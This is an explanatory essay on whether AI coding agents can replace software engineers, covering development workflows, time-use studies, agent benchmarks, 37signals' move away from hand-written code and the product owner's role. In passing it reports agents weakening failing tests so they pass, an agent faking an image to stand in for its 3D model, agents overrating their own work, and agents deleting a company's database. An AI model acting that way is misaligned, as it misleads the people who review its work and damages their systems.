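# Replacing programmers with AI coding agents: effects on firms, jobs and the knowledge needed to maintain software

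## How software is made and maintained, and what coding agents do

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a body of code, edits files, runs programs and tests, and repeats these steps until a task seems done. Software firms began using coding agents in early 2025, and as of late 2026 agents write most of the new code at several well-known firms. Some firms say they need fewer engineers as a result. Writing code was only part of an engineer's job before agents, which matters when judging this claim.

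### One change, from request to repair

A hypothetical company sells dental practices a booking program that emails patients a reminder the day before an appointment. Several practices ask for text messages instead, because their patients don't read email.

The request goes first to the product owner (in many firms, a product manager), who decides what a software team builds, in what order, and whether the result is acceptable. The product owner has dozens of other requests waiting and may turn this one down, or may find out that the practices actually want fewer missed appointments, which text messages are only one way to achieve. If the product owner accepts the request, someone writes a specification, a statement of what the program must do. The instruction "send a text message" leaves out who pays for the messages and what happens when the number on file is a landline or the patient is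 six years old. While writing the code, the engineer will decide whatever the specification leaves open, knowingly or not.

The team records the job as an issue, an entry in a shared list of tasks, and an engineer takes it on. The team keeps its code in a repository, which holds the project's files and the full history of their changes. The engineer opens a branch, a separate line of work that doesn't affect anyone else's, and starts by reading the existing code. An established program has an architecture, a division into parts with rules for how they work together, and new code has to fit it. For example, the rules might allow only one part of the booking program to send messages. The engineer then writes the code and records it in commits, each of which is a change to the repository that has a description and can be reversed. The engineer also adds tests, small programs that run the new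 code and check, for instance, that a cancelled appointment triggers no message.

When the work seems finished, the engineer opens a pull request, a set of changes submitted for review before it joins the main code. In code review, a colleague reads the changes, asks for corrections and approves them. This catches mistakes and means a second person knows how the reminders work. The engineer then merges the changes into the main code, and the team packages them with others into a release, a numbered version of the program for its users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes much the same sequence as the usual one on GitHub, the largest site where developers store and share code.

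Maintenance is all the work done on a program after its first release: repairs, adaptation to changed circumstances, and new features. The text-message reminder was therefore already maintenance, since the practices were using the program when they asked for it. Suppose that three years later the phone company that carries the messages shuts down its old interface, and a different engineer has to change the code. The engineer finds a rule that, for one group of practices, no message goes out before eight in the morning. The code doesn't show whether this is a legal requirement, a promise to one customer, or a leftover from a test. If the first engineer has left without writing the reason down, the second has to guess or ask around. A program's maintainability is how easily and safely someone can make such a change. It depends partly on the code and partly on whether anyone still has what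 the computer scientist Peter Naur called the "theory" of the program, an understanding of how it works and why it was written that way.

When people keep using a program, these later changes end up costing more than the first version, mostly because they go on for longer. Suppliers, laws, operating systems and customers' wishes keep changing, so the program needs changes for as long as it has users. If five engineers build the booking program in one year and two maintain it for the next ten, the first version takes five years of work and maintenance takes twenty. If the owner scraps a program after a year, the first version costs more than the later changes.

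According to Sonar's *How much time do developers spend actually writing code*, a survey by a company that sells tools for checking code, software developers spend 22% of their time on code maintenance and another 39% writing new code or improving existing code. These are shares of working hours, not of any one program's lifetime cost. Because the survey groups improvements with new code, the 22% is too low for maintenance in the full sense, which includes improving code already in use.

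### An engineer's day before agents

*Today was a Good Day* (Meyer, Barr and colleagues, 2019) reports on 5,971 responses from professional developers at Microsoft, who described their workdays and estimated how they had spent them. People still quote its finding that little of the day went into development. *Satisfaction and Performance of Software Developers during Enforced Work from Home* (Russo and colleagues, 2021) reprints the 2019 study's breakdown of a typical day: coding 17% (15% in Russo's running text), meetings 15%, fixing bugs 14%, email 10%, testing 8%, code review 5%, writing specifications 3% and documentation 1%.

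These are self-reports from one large company, but they seem to apply fairly well elsewhere. Russo and colleagues gave the same list of activities to 192 engineers, most of them in Europe and the United States, who were working from home during the lockdowns of April 2020. Coding took 18% of their time, and the overall ranking of activities was similar. In *Time Warp* (2025), a later survey of 484 Microsoft developers, coding took 11% of the week and meetings took 12%, while the developers' ideal share for coding was 20%. Amazon Web Services gave about the same share for coding in a post covered in *Amazon says developers spend ‘just one hour per day’ on actual coding* (Lake, 2024).

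Other studies give widely different figures, though, and the 2019 paper cited earlier estimates from 9% to 61%. Much of that spread probably comes from what each study counted as coding. Meyer, Zueger and colleagues (2020) express the same range as 39% to 91% of working time spent on everything other than development, which suggests that the top figures cover all of development, not just writing code. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), which reviews several of these studies, reports that surveys with finely divided categories give 11% to 16%, and that the share passes 60% once "coding" includes debugging and refactoring (rearranging code without changing what it does). So the small numbers are right for typing new code, but not for all the work that touches code.

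### Three generations of tools

Demirer and colleagues, who studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, divide AI coding tools into three generations.

Autocomplete came first, with GitHub Copilot in June 2022. It suggests the next few lines in the editor as the developer types, and the developer accepts or ignores them. From late 2022 developers also pasted questions and code into chatbots such as ChatGPT and copied the answers back.

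Agents that work alongside the developer, such as Cursor and Claude Code, appeared in early 2025. Economists call them synchronous or "sync" agents. The developer describes a task in ordinary language. The agent searches the repository, proposes edits across several files, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. The developer watches, approves or rejects the changes, and remains responsible for merging them into the main code.

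Asynchronous agents work alone on a whole task and return the result when they finish. GitHub introduced its version on 19 May 2025. A developer assigns the agent an issue, as they would to a colleague. The agent starts a computer in the cloud, finds the relevant code, edits it, runs the tests and records its commits in a draft pull request, and the developer then gets a notice to review it. Developers give tasks to OpenAI's Codex on a separate website, but the result is also a pull request. In the booking example, a developer could assign the issue about text messages straight to such an agent, and no one would see the code until the proposal was finished.

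The line between the two kinds of agent has blurred, since Codex and Claude Code work in either way depending on the task. By February 2026, as Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s Codex and Anthropic’s Claude spark coding revolution*, reported, Anthropic's newest model also let users set a team of agents to work on different parts of one project at once. What separates the generations more cleanly is how far along the chain from code to release each of them reaches. Demirer and colleagues map it roughly like this:

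| Step | Autocomplete | Agent beside the developer | Agent working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing lines of code | speeds up the developer | writes, developer checks | writes |
| Editing across files | no part | writes, developer checks | writes |
| Commits and pull requests | no part | helps, for example with summaries | produces them |
| Releases | no part | no part | no part |

In their account, a person still reviews the lone agent's pull request before it is merged into the main code. The table leaves out the earlier decision that dental practices need text messages.

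### Vibe coding and agentic engineering

People can use the same coding agent in two very different ways. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, complain that people call both "vibe coding". In the strict sense, a vibe coder tells the agent what to make, lets it run, and accepts the code without reading it, perhaps without being able to, and so notices problems only when something visibly breaks. In agentic engineering, a newer term for what most professionals do with agents, an engineer directs the work, checks it and is responsible for the result.

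Narayanan and Kapoor treat these as two ends of a spectrum with no sharp line between them, which seems right. A dentist who has an agent make a page for sorting holiday photos loses little by not reading the code, but not reading it is dangerous if the program stores patients' records.

Supervising coding agents is tiring. Simon Willison, a developer who writes widely about AI tools, has described being mentally exhausted by eleven in the morning from doing it. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite some quantitative evidence from SWE-chat, a collection of logged sessions between open-source developers and coding agents. Only 44% of the agents' code ended up in the developers' commits. Developers asked for help understanding existing code (19% of requests) more often than they asked for new code (13%). They had volunteered to have their sessions logged, so the numbers may not hold for the whole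 profession, but they fit with a working day spent largely on reading and judging.

### How much of the new code agents write

Several technology firms say that AI writes most of their new code. In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generates 75% of the company's new code. The share had been 25% in 2024 and 50% in the autumn of 2025, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026), which adds that Meta was aiming for a level similar to Google's by the middle of the year. Snap, the maker of Snapchat, reported 65% the same month. By February, Anthropic had told Fortune that AI wrote 70% to 90% of its code, and the head of its Claude Code product said that Claude Code wrote about 90% of its own code. Spotify's co-chief executive said that the company's best developers had not written a line of code since December.

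In late October 2026, people were still citing the April figure for Google. GitHub has newer numbers for its whole platform. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that agents started more than 40% of all pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March.

These figures measure different things. Google's covers new code, GitHub's counts pull requests of any size, and Spotify's statement concerns only its best developers. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) also cites a survey of 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of their code in 2025. The article concludes that no one has yet measured the share for the whole industry.

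Even a perfect measurement of AI's share of new code would be little evidence of replacement. Suppose a firm's engineers write 100 lines a day in total, both before and after agents arrive, and the agents add 300. AI now writes 75% of the firm's new code, while the engineers write as much as before. At Spotify and on the Claude Code team, by contrast, people say they have stopped typing code altogether. The percentage alone is not enough to distinguish the two situations. Agents do increase the volume of code, and Demirer and colleagues estimate that developers who adopted supervised agents produced 741% more lines.

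The time-use studies support the same conclusion. An engineer who spent 17% of the day on coding, and could hand all of it to an agent without spending any time on supervision, would have room for about 20% more work, a welcome gain but far too little to replace the engineer. Agents do more than write code, however. If they also took over bug fixing (14% of the day) and testing (8%), again with no time spent on supervision, the engineer would have room for about 64% more work. The Microsoft figures are therefore compatible with large effects on staffing, but these would come from agents taking over several kinds of work at once, and the share of code written by AI measures only one of them. *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) quotes Pichai as saying that the code is AI-generated "& approved by engineers", so people were still reading and approving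 it.

### Three meanings of "replace"

Much of the quarrel over whether agents replace programmers comes from using one word for three different events.

At the firms above, agents have clearly taken over typing code and, to varying degrees, testing and fixing bugs.

An agent can also remove a job, when a firm employs fewer engineers because those who remain can do the same work with agents. But an agent can take over a task without removing a job, because the firm may use the saved time to build more or to review what the agents wrote. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools and found that gains in coding did not fully pass through to the firms' output or employment. In April 2026, Snap's chief executive moved from a claim about tasks to a claim about jobs when he announced about 1,000 layoffs, gave AI as the main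 reason and also mentioned the 65% figure.

Finally, a business can do without an engineering team. The booking company might keep its product owner, dismiss everyone who writes or reviews code, and have agents make whatever the product owner asks for. Or a dental practice might stop buying the program and have an agent build a replacement. In both cases, no employee can read the code. The arrangement is tested only later, perhaps after three years, when the phone company changes its interface and someone has to work out what the rule about eight in the morning was for.

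## Whether agents that iterate on code can replace engineers

The booking company could dismiss its engineers only if agents did everything the engineers did, including detecting errors. Agents detect errors far more reliably in some kinds of work than in others because of how they operate.

### The loop and what stops it

A language model on its own produces text. In a coding agent, a program runs the commands the model writes, such as one to open a file, and adds each result to a record of the session. The model reads the record and writes the next command. In *Promoting AI agents* (2026), David Heinemeier Hansson, the creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails, attributed the improvement in agents in late 2025 partly to better models but more to tools that let agents run tests and search the web.

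Suppose a dental practice reports that patients who move an appointment get two reminders, one of them for the old time. The agent first searches the repository for "reminder" and reads the files that turn up. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. SerpApi's *Why is Ruby on Rails a great fit for AI agents* explains that when a long session reaches this limit, most agents condense the earlier part and lose much of its detail. Compact code therefore helps agents as well as people. *Pencils Down, Notation Up* (intertwingly, 2026) compares two versions of one chat program. The Rails version is about 60,000 tokens (fragments of words) and fits in an agent's context window. A machine translation into the lower-level language C, which includes the framework's own code, is about 4 million tokens and doesn't fit.

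Next, the agent plans the fix and finds that moving an appointment creates a new reminder but leaves the old one in place. Before changing the code, it writes a test that books an appointment, moves it and counts the reminders. The test fails because there are two reminders instead of one. The agent then edits the code so that moving an appointment deletes the old reminder, and runs all the project's tests. The new test passes, but an older one fails with a message that a patient's confirmation has disappeared. The agent discovers that the program stores confirmations together with reminders, so it tries again, this time keeping the old reminder and correcting its time. Every test passes, and the agent opens a pull request. The older test, which an engineer had written years before, let the agent find the mistake in its first repair without anyone pointing it out.

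The loop ends when the model outputs a message saying the task is finished instead of another command. If there are tests, this usually happens when they pass. The loop can also end because the user interrupts or the time or money runs out. Passing tests don't prove that a repair is good. Without the older test, the agent would have stopped one round earlier and deleted patients' confirmations. An agent can also make a failing test pass by weakening it, so a reviewer should carefully check any test the agent has changed.

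Agents do very well on small tasks with a clear way to check the result. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) gave eight models 21 small tasks in an existing web application, three times each. They worded the tasks like real bug reports, security findings and feature requests. The best model succeeded in 58 of its 63 runs (92%), and a newer model they tested in September 2026 matched it.

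Now suppose older patients complain that the booking page is confusing. The agent can read the code, plan a simpler page and build it. The existing tests pass both before and after the change, so they can't show whether the new page is clearer. The agent stops when it judges the page good enough, and nothing corrects that judgement until patients use the page.

A second agent can act as a critic. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, tried this on the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects such as ring designs, floor plans, advertising videos and web apps. Human evaluators compare each agent's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same brief. The Center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that agents tended to overrate their own work, so the Center had a critic inspect each result as a demanding client would. Results improved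 when the first agent revised its work until the critic accepted it or the budget ran out (50 dollars for most models).

Agents made poor judges, though. The Center built an automated judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on older AI models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while people had accepted 6.25%. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, it accepted 18.8% and people 8.33%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture that was supposed to show its 3D model of a bathroom. A judge has to open the 3D model to catch this. Both AI models are several releases old, and newer judges may do better. Still, when an agent revises its work only until a critic is satisfied, the critic's judgment limits how good the result can be.

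Training has widened the gap between tasks whose results a program can check and other tasks. Developers improve models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is easiest to use when a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that coding and mathematics have gained most.

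Much engineering work falls somewhere between easy and hard for an agent to check. On the feature requests in the Rails benchmark, which are larger than the 21 small tasks, the best model scored 53.3% and most scored 15% to 35%, according to *Look at all the things he's not doing* (Croll, 2026). Engineers can make a task easier by giving the agent something to check its work against. Croll had agents translate a library from JavaScript to Ruby overnight, using the original library's tests to check the result. An existing program can also serve as the check, which helps explain why agents have done so well at large rewrites.

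### Week-long tasks and paid projects

The case for replacement rests first on how quickly agents have come to finish longer jobs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this by a model's "time horizon". If a skilled person needs time *t* for a task, METR's original method estimates the model's chance of success as

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is *h*, the task length at which the chance is one half.

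In January 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured on software tasks was about five hours. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year and gave about a one-in-five chance that it would pass 40. By early March, METR had measured a newer model at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that these forecasts were already much too conservative. The new estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long.

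METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the latest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase per year.

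Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of the tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. This makes the early gains on METR's curve somewhat less impressive, but it has little effect on the recent ones, because difficulty rises fairly steadily beyond 30 minutes.

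A bigger limitation for a firm is that the horizon is defined by a 50% success rate. A model fails half the time on tasks of that length, so a person or another system has to identify the failures, and a week-long task leaves a lot to check.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen even more abruptly. In October 2025, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists 41.3% for that model, released in November, compared with 17.9% for the version released ten weeks earlier and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

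The index doesn't test whether agents could replace engineers in deciding what to build or in maintaining it, though. The client has already decided what to commission and written the brief, and the project ends on delivery. Many of the projects aren't software. The index does show that an agent can work from a client's ordinary description and attached files to produce something that people judge as good as paid work. Two years ago, a standard argument for why freelancers were safe was that AI couldn't do this.

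### Hansson's change of mind

Hansson co-owns 37signals, which makes the project-management program Basecamp and the email service HEY. He was long one of the best-known defenders of writing code by hand. According to Huxiu's *程序员何处去？* (2026), he once wrote on his blog that he would rather retire than permanently hand his coding over to AI. By January 2026 he was praising agents' ability to produce work fit for real products, but he added that he was "nowhere close" to letting them write 90% of the code while maintaining quality.

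That spring 37signals let its designers build the last features of Basecamp 5 by vibe coding. Each pull request looked plausible, but after 20 or 30 were merged, the architecture was "a little like Swiss cheese", in Hansson's words. The firm went back to manual review and let only programmers handle the code. FastTube's *DHHが語る「手書きコードの終わり」とエージェント時代のRails* (2026), a detailed summary of his September keynote, reports that he now thinks the firm drew the wrong conclusion, because the designers' work would probably have gone as planned with Claude Fable 5, which appeared in June.

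On 23 September, at the Rails World conference in Austin, Hansson announced that 37signals had gone "pencils down", meaning its staff no longer routinely write code by hand. He also said that he had retired as a professional programmer, although he had once presented these two steps as alternatives. Coelho writes in *Be Q, Not James Bond* that hand-typed code at the firm now needs a justification, such as an error in a live system. When Hansson asked the audience of 1,200 who still wrote a substantial amount of code by hand each week, about five people raised their hands.

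37signals is also rebuilding HEY as six separate apps, with a new server program in Rust, a language Hansson dislikes and doesn't read. *DHH, AI, and the Future of Rails* (Tagwerker, 2026) describes him judging that code from outside, as a black box, much as a business owner judges software from a hired team. He expects others to follow very soon, and Norman, in *What About Rails?*, quotes him as saying that by the end of the year it would be "virtually all programmers, virtually all companies". In a podcast interview on StationLM he said that "we might have hit peak programmer", since the same work would need fewer programmers.

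A change of mind by someone with so much invested in the opposite view is stronger evidence than another endorsement from a firm that sells AI. It is good evidence that agents can take over typing code, but weaker evidence that they can replace engineers, because the people at 37signals who direct the agents are experienced programmers and designers. When an agent fails, they write code by hand for a while and then "fix the factory". Norman points out that the firm sells simple products and rewrote them from time to time even before AI. The HEY server can be checked against the old HEY. The six apps were about a week old when Hansson showed them, too new to provide evidence about maintenance.

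### Brooks and the sandwich

The best-known argument against large gains from any programming tool is Fred Brooks's essay "No Silver Bullet" (1986). It separates the accidental complexity of software, which comes from clumsy languages and tools, from its essential complexity, which comes from the problem itself. In the booking program, the commands for talking to the phone company are accidental, while the questions of who pays for the messages and what should happen when the patient is six years old are essential.

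Brooks's conclusion follows from arithmetic. If accidental work takes up a share *a* of the total, a tool that removes all of it multiplies output by 1/(1 − *a*). A tenfold gain would need *a* to be at least 90%, and Brooks thought that better tools had already brought the share well below that.

The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that tools don't reduce the essential work. Compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, didn't reduce it because a compiler starts from a complete statement of what the program must do. Agents start from incomplete statements and reduce essential work by guessing the rest. If the request for text messages doesn't mention landlines, an agent will choose what to do, perhaps emailing patients with landlines, and no person need ever think about it. The guesses are good where there is a conventional answer and poor where the answer depends on something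 outside the repository, like a promise to one customer.

Aaron Patterson, a longtime Rails developer, argued in a Rails World talk that Croll quotes that AI is not merely the next compiler. Programmers don't read a compiler's output because the compiler guarantees that the result will behave as if the machine had run the code as written. Instructions in English come with no such guarantee.

Narayanan and Kapoor update Brooks's distinction by describing software work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Deciding means choosing and specifying what to build, executing means designing and writing it, and delivering means testing, integrating, maintaining and being accountable for it. A project moves back and forth among these kinds of work, and all of them require an understanding of the code, the business and its surroundings. They argue that agents have compressed execution but left deciding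 and delivering much as they were, so even instant and perfect execution would now change little. As evidence, they cite findings that developers write much more code with agents but release only a little more software.

They also expect people to keep a substantial role in the top layer. Once an agent can make a decision well, competitors' agents can make it too, so people turn to harder decisions. Because software keeps growing more complex, they see no limit to this process.

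The sandwich is a better guide than the share of code written by AI, but its layers are less separate than it suggests. Testing and maintenance belong to the "deliver" layer, yet agents already do some of this work. In the loop above, the agent wrote a test, ran the others and repaired its own mistake. Simon Willison commented on the essay that AI also helped him with deciding and verifying, and that a deep understanding of the problems and the solutions remained essential to his value. The argument that decisions move upward shows that some human decisions will stay valuable, but not that engineers will make them or that there will be enough of them to occupy as many engineers as there are today.

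### Ability, liability and choice

Narayanan and Kapoor say that limits on capability are not why the two outer layers resist automation. Yet one reason they expect teams to keep checking what they ship is that today's AI is too unreliable to go unchecked, which is a limit on capability. Their other reason is that society can insist on human accountability through liability law, regulation and professional norms, even if the technical barriers disappear. The first reason weakens as models improve, so it matters whether the second is enough on its own.

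AI models are still limited in ability. In METR's November tests, models designed new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task is much like running a booking company, but both require judgement on questions that no test can settle.

Agents sometimes seem to show poor judgement because they lack information. Tagwerker observes that an agent has only the information people put in its prompt. An agent that could read the company's contracts and customer emails might find the reason for the rule about eight in the morning faster than an engineer could, but even a more capable model won't find a reason that nobody wrote down.

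Those who expect full automation have a strong reply to doubts about agents' ability. Hansson argues that critics keep judging the last model, and his answer to the Basecamp failure and similar complaints is, in effect, that a better one will arrive soon. He expects the "agentic drill bit" to continue down through Rust and assembler until it reaches "computing bedrock". Cotra's experience gives him some support, since progress overtook a professional forecaster of these trends within two months. So does the rise from 17.9% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index in ten weeks.

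Croll objects that this is no plan for the meantime, when other people have to deal with the bad code. Hansson can refuse a sloppy contribution, but an engineer called at three in the morning because of one has to deal with it. The complaint is fair in 2026, but it isn't much of an argument about what will happen by 2030.

Deciding also involves authority. However good an agent's advice is, the owners or someone they appoint must choose whether the company spends its money on text messages or on something else. The person who chooses need not be an engineer, so the product owner's part of deciding seems the safest from automation.

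The law matters more for verification. Someone has to answer for a program that leaks patients' records, and an agent can't pay damages or lose a licence. But liability falls mainly on the firm, and it doesn't by itself require anyone to read the code. A firm might manage its liability by having one engineer sign off the work of fifty agents, or by buying insurance. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who supervises while the machine does the lifting. The comparison fits the kind of work engineers would do, but a building site needs far fewer crane operators than it once needed people to carry bricks. Their hope for the number of jobs depends on a separate argument, that cheaper software will greatly increase demand for it.

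The remaining possibility is that firms choose to keep people in control. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge the objection that firms won't pay for this when it costs so much. They answer that agents deleting a company's database make the news because such carelessness is unusual, but concede that nobody has good data on whether it is spreading. 37signals is at least a partial counterexample. It is a respected firm with paying customers, and it chose to stop reading some of its code though no law required it to.

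If agents come to make decisions and verify code as well as good engineers, whether they replace those engineers will probably depend on the kind of software. Where a fault would do little harm and customers don't care who checked the work, a product owner with a group of agents could replace the team, and competition would push firms to make that change. Where a fault can injure someone or expose their records, the law can keep a person responsible, but that person can do more than sign only if they still understand the program.

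## The product owner's role and the feedback from users

A product owner with agents and no engineers would have to make every decision that a whole team makes now. In Scrum, a widely used method for organising software teams, the product owner is accountable for maximising the value of what the team makes, according to Scrum.org's *What is a Product Owner?*. The product owner sets a goal for the product and orders the backlog, the list of everything the team might do next. Other people can write the entries, but the product owner still answers for the result. The product owner is one person, so anyone who wants a change has to persuade that person. Most of the debate about AI uses the title "product manager" instead.

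### Two feedback loops

A team learns whether its work is any good from tests and from users. In the inner loop, the team tests its code, and a round takes minutes. In the outer loop, which takes days or weeks, the team releases something, watches what people do with it, hears their complaints and reconsiders what to build next.

In *Three Key Loops for Building Great Software* (2026), Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the training company DeepLearning.AI, describes another loop between these two, in which a developer looks at the running product every hour or so and steers the agent. When Ng built an app to teach his daughter to type, the agent worked for about an hour at a time, checking the app in a web browser. Ng then changed his mind several times about the visual design and which cat costumes she could unlock as she learned, questions that the agent's tests couldn't have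 settled.

Agents have made the inner loop much faster. Ng finds that they have also shortened the middle loop, because they now catch most of the bugs he used to find by hand. Users still take about as long as before to notice a new feature, try it and decide whether it helps.

### "Let customers pause their subscription"

Suppose an online language school charges 30 dollars on the first of each month, and its product owner asks an agent to "let customers pause their subscription". One customer pays on 1 April, pauses on 11 April and comes back on 11 May. The product owner hasn't specified how the software should handle her case.

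| Open question | One reasonable answer | Another reasonable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Billing date | Charge her on 11 May and on the 11th from then on | Keep the first of the month and charge for part of May |
| Access during the pause | Lock the lessons on 11 April | Leave them open until the end of April, which she has paid for |
| Discounts | A six-month discount keeps running during the pause | The discount stops and resumes with the subscription |
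| Invoices | Send none | Send an invoice for zero, which a business customer may need |
| Reminder emails | Stop all email | Stop lesson reminders but warn her before charging resumes |

Each of the five questions has two possible answers, so 32 features fit the request. Some answers raise further questions. For example, if the school locks the lessons on 11 April, it has to decide whether to credit her 20 dollars for the 20 days she paid for and couldn't use. An agent with an independent 80% chance of guessing each answer correctly would get all five right about a third of the time.

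When engineers built such a feature, they met these questions one by one. The engineer changing the billing code would see that it assumed one payment a month and ask the product owner, who might ask the accountant. A colleague reviewing the pull request might ask about discounts. Even then, some questions went unasked, and the engineer settled them by habit or by accident. But the engineer had at least worked through the code, and could often explain the choice when the first complaint arrived.

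An agent can settle all five in a few minutes without mentioning any of them. It then writes tests, which pass. *Agent Trajectories as Evidence for Software Quality Assurance* (2026) warns that tests from the same workflow may repeat the agent's assumptions instead of challenging them. If the agent assumed that discounts keep running, it will probably also write a test that checks that they do. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) calls the result "working-but-wrong" code. One of its examples is a program that stores passwords with an outdated method, which the developer corrects only because the tool lists the choice. At the language school, the discount mistake would surface in the outer loop, perhaps a month later, when a customer disputes a charge.

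A product owner who reads an agent's plan beforehand can still miss decisions they would disagree with. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes a man building a website for reviewing conference papers. The agent's long plan says that authors won't learn who reviewed them. He accepts it without noticing that reviewers will still see the authors' names, which he didn't want. The researchers built a tool that instead asks yes-or-no questions, keeps the answers in a list and writes tests for each one. In a study, 14 programmers had a more accurate idea of what the code did when they used this tool than when they used an ordinary planning agent. The study was small, but the approach suits the problem because a question is harder to overlook than a sentence in a plan.

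A larger test, *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), shows more clearly how much asking questions helps. It turned 100 freelance software jobs, each worth at least 4,000 dollars, into tasks with incomplete requests. An agent could question a simulated client, another AI model that knew the full requirements, and then had to build the software without further help. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% of the tasks when it couldn't ask anything, 49% when it could, and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% after asking questions.

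The 6% probably makes guessing look worse than it is. The agent also had to learn from the client how to format the program's inputs and outputs, and a program that got the format wrong would fail even if it was otherwise sensible. But the simulated client was easier to work with than a real one because it had an answer to every question, whereas the school's product owner may never have thought about discounts.

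In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, those who interrupted an agent mostly did so because it had misunderstood the task, and seldom to stop a risky action. The practitioners in *What Should I Do?* (2026) wanted a person to approve the result whenever AI infers unstated requirements or decides business logic.

In *Make All Your Tokens (and Your Brainwork) Count*, Ng recommends writing a poor specification in ten minutes, letting the agent build from it, examining the agent's assumptions and then improving the specification. He also has the agent record his decisions in a file so that it doesn't forget them. This works well for a prototype, where a wrong guess does no harm. Ng himself advises thinking more in advance for large systems, and a program that charges customers' cards deserves the same care. With either approach, someone who knows the business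 has to read the agent's assumptions, and there are more of them to read as agents build more.

### Deciding what to build as the constraint

Ng has become the best-known proponent of the view that deciding what to build now limits software teams. In *How to Get Through the Product Management Bottleneck* (2025), he compares coding agents to the typewriter, which made writing easier and left writers stuck on what to write. Agents build quickly from a given specification, so progress depends on how fast someone can decide what to specify, especially in new projects. He recommends product managers who understand users well enough to make quick decisions by instinct, and who use data to improve that instinct.

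Ng's own example shows the risk of deciding quickly by instinct. His team couldn't agree which of four features users would prefer, so it surveyed about 1,000 of them, and the answer contradicted what he had believed. Without the survey, his instinct would have led to the wrong decision. He sensibly concluded that he should correct his understanding of users before deciding.

If deciding what to build is the constraint, firms should want more people making those decisions for each engineer. *The New Bottleneck in Product Development* (2026), a post on Scrum.org, gives the usual ratio as four to ten engineers per product manager. Ng writes in *AI-Native Software Development Needs Generalists* that some teams are going from about eight engineers per product manager to one. Breunig (2025), in *Bottleneck or Bisect*, quotes Ng on a team that asked for one product manager and half an engineer,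 which Ng wasn't sure was a good idea. A firm with eight engineers and one product manager can reach one-to-one by hiring seven more product managers or by dismissing seven engineers, so the ratio alone is weak evidence about jobs.

Ng thinks teams can do better than pairing one product manager with one engineer, because the conversation between the two becomes the slow part. The fastest teams he sees have engineers who make product decisions themselves. Breunig expects the product manager's job to split in two. Some product managers would work beside customers and build quickly, while others would look after the shared platform, its security and its legal compliance.

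In *TBM 427*, John Cutler, who writes a newsletter about product work, argues that the idea of a moving bottleneck is wrong because deciding, learning, building and supporting all affect one another. He has seen startups with excellent engineers and fairly trivial work that still held themselves back. If coding was a firm's only constraint, he adds, competitors with the same tools will now overtake it. He also suspects that the bottleneck idea is popular because it helps to justify cuts, and mentions consultants who offer to shrink a workforce by 30% in two years.

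This is a good objection to the slogan, and to any firm that expects more product managers to fix everything. Ng's narrower claim still holds. A small team that builds a first version in a day instead of a month will spend more of its time deciding what to build, even if it has other problems.

The product consultant Rich Mironov (2026) agrees in *Code Isn't Product* that deciding what to build matters more now, but thinks Ng's account leaves out the customers, who have no more time or money for new software than before. He also doubts that one engineer can both decide what to build and build it for most products. Engineers at Hewlett-Packard used to build instruments for the person at the next bench, whose needs they knew from their own work. An engineer who builds for veterinarians or firefighters has to find out what they need.

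In *10x Coding Speed Won't 10x Revenue* (2026), Mironov supposes that four in ten new products break even. He calculates that if firms build 100 instead of ten and customers' budgets stay the same, about four will still succeed, or perhaps six if lower prices enlarge the market. He assumes that demand is the limit but doesn't demonstrate it, so his calculation only shows what follows if he is right.

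### How many ideas a team can test

Firms with many users have measured how often their ideas work by running A/B tests, which randomly assign users to the old or new version and compare what the two groups do. Kohavi and Dmitriev (2016) report that, of the ideas Microsoft's teams thought worth building, about a third helped, a third made no measurable difference and a third did harm.

Say a team builds *b* ideas a quarter, has enough users to test *t* of them, and a share *p* of its ideas help. The number of proven improvements is roughly

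*p* × min(*b*, *t*).

If a third of ideas improve the product, a team that builds and tests ten ideas a quarter gets about three improvements. If agents let it build 40 ideas but it can still test only ten, the number of improvements stays at about three.

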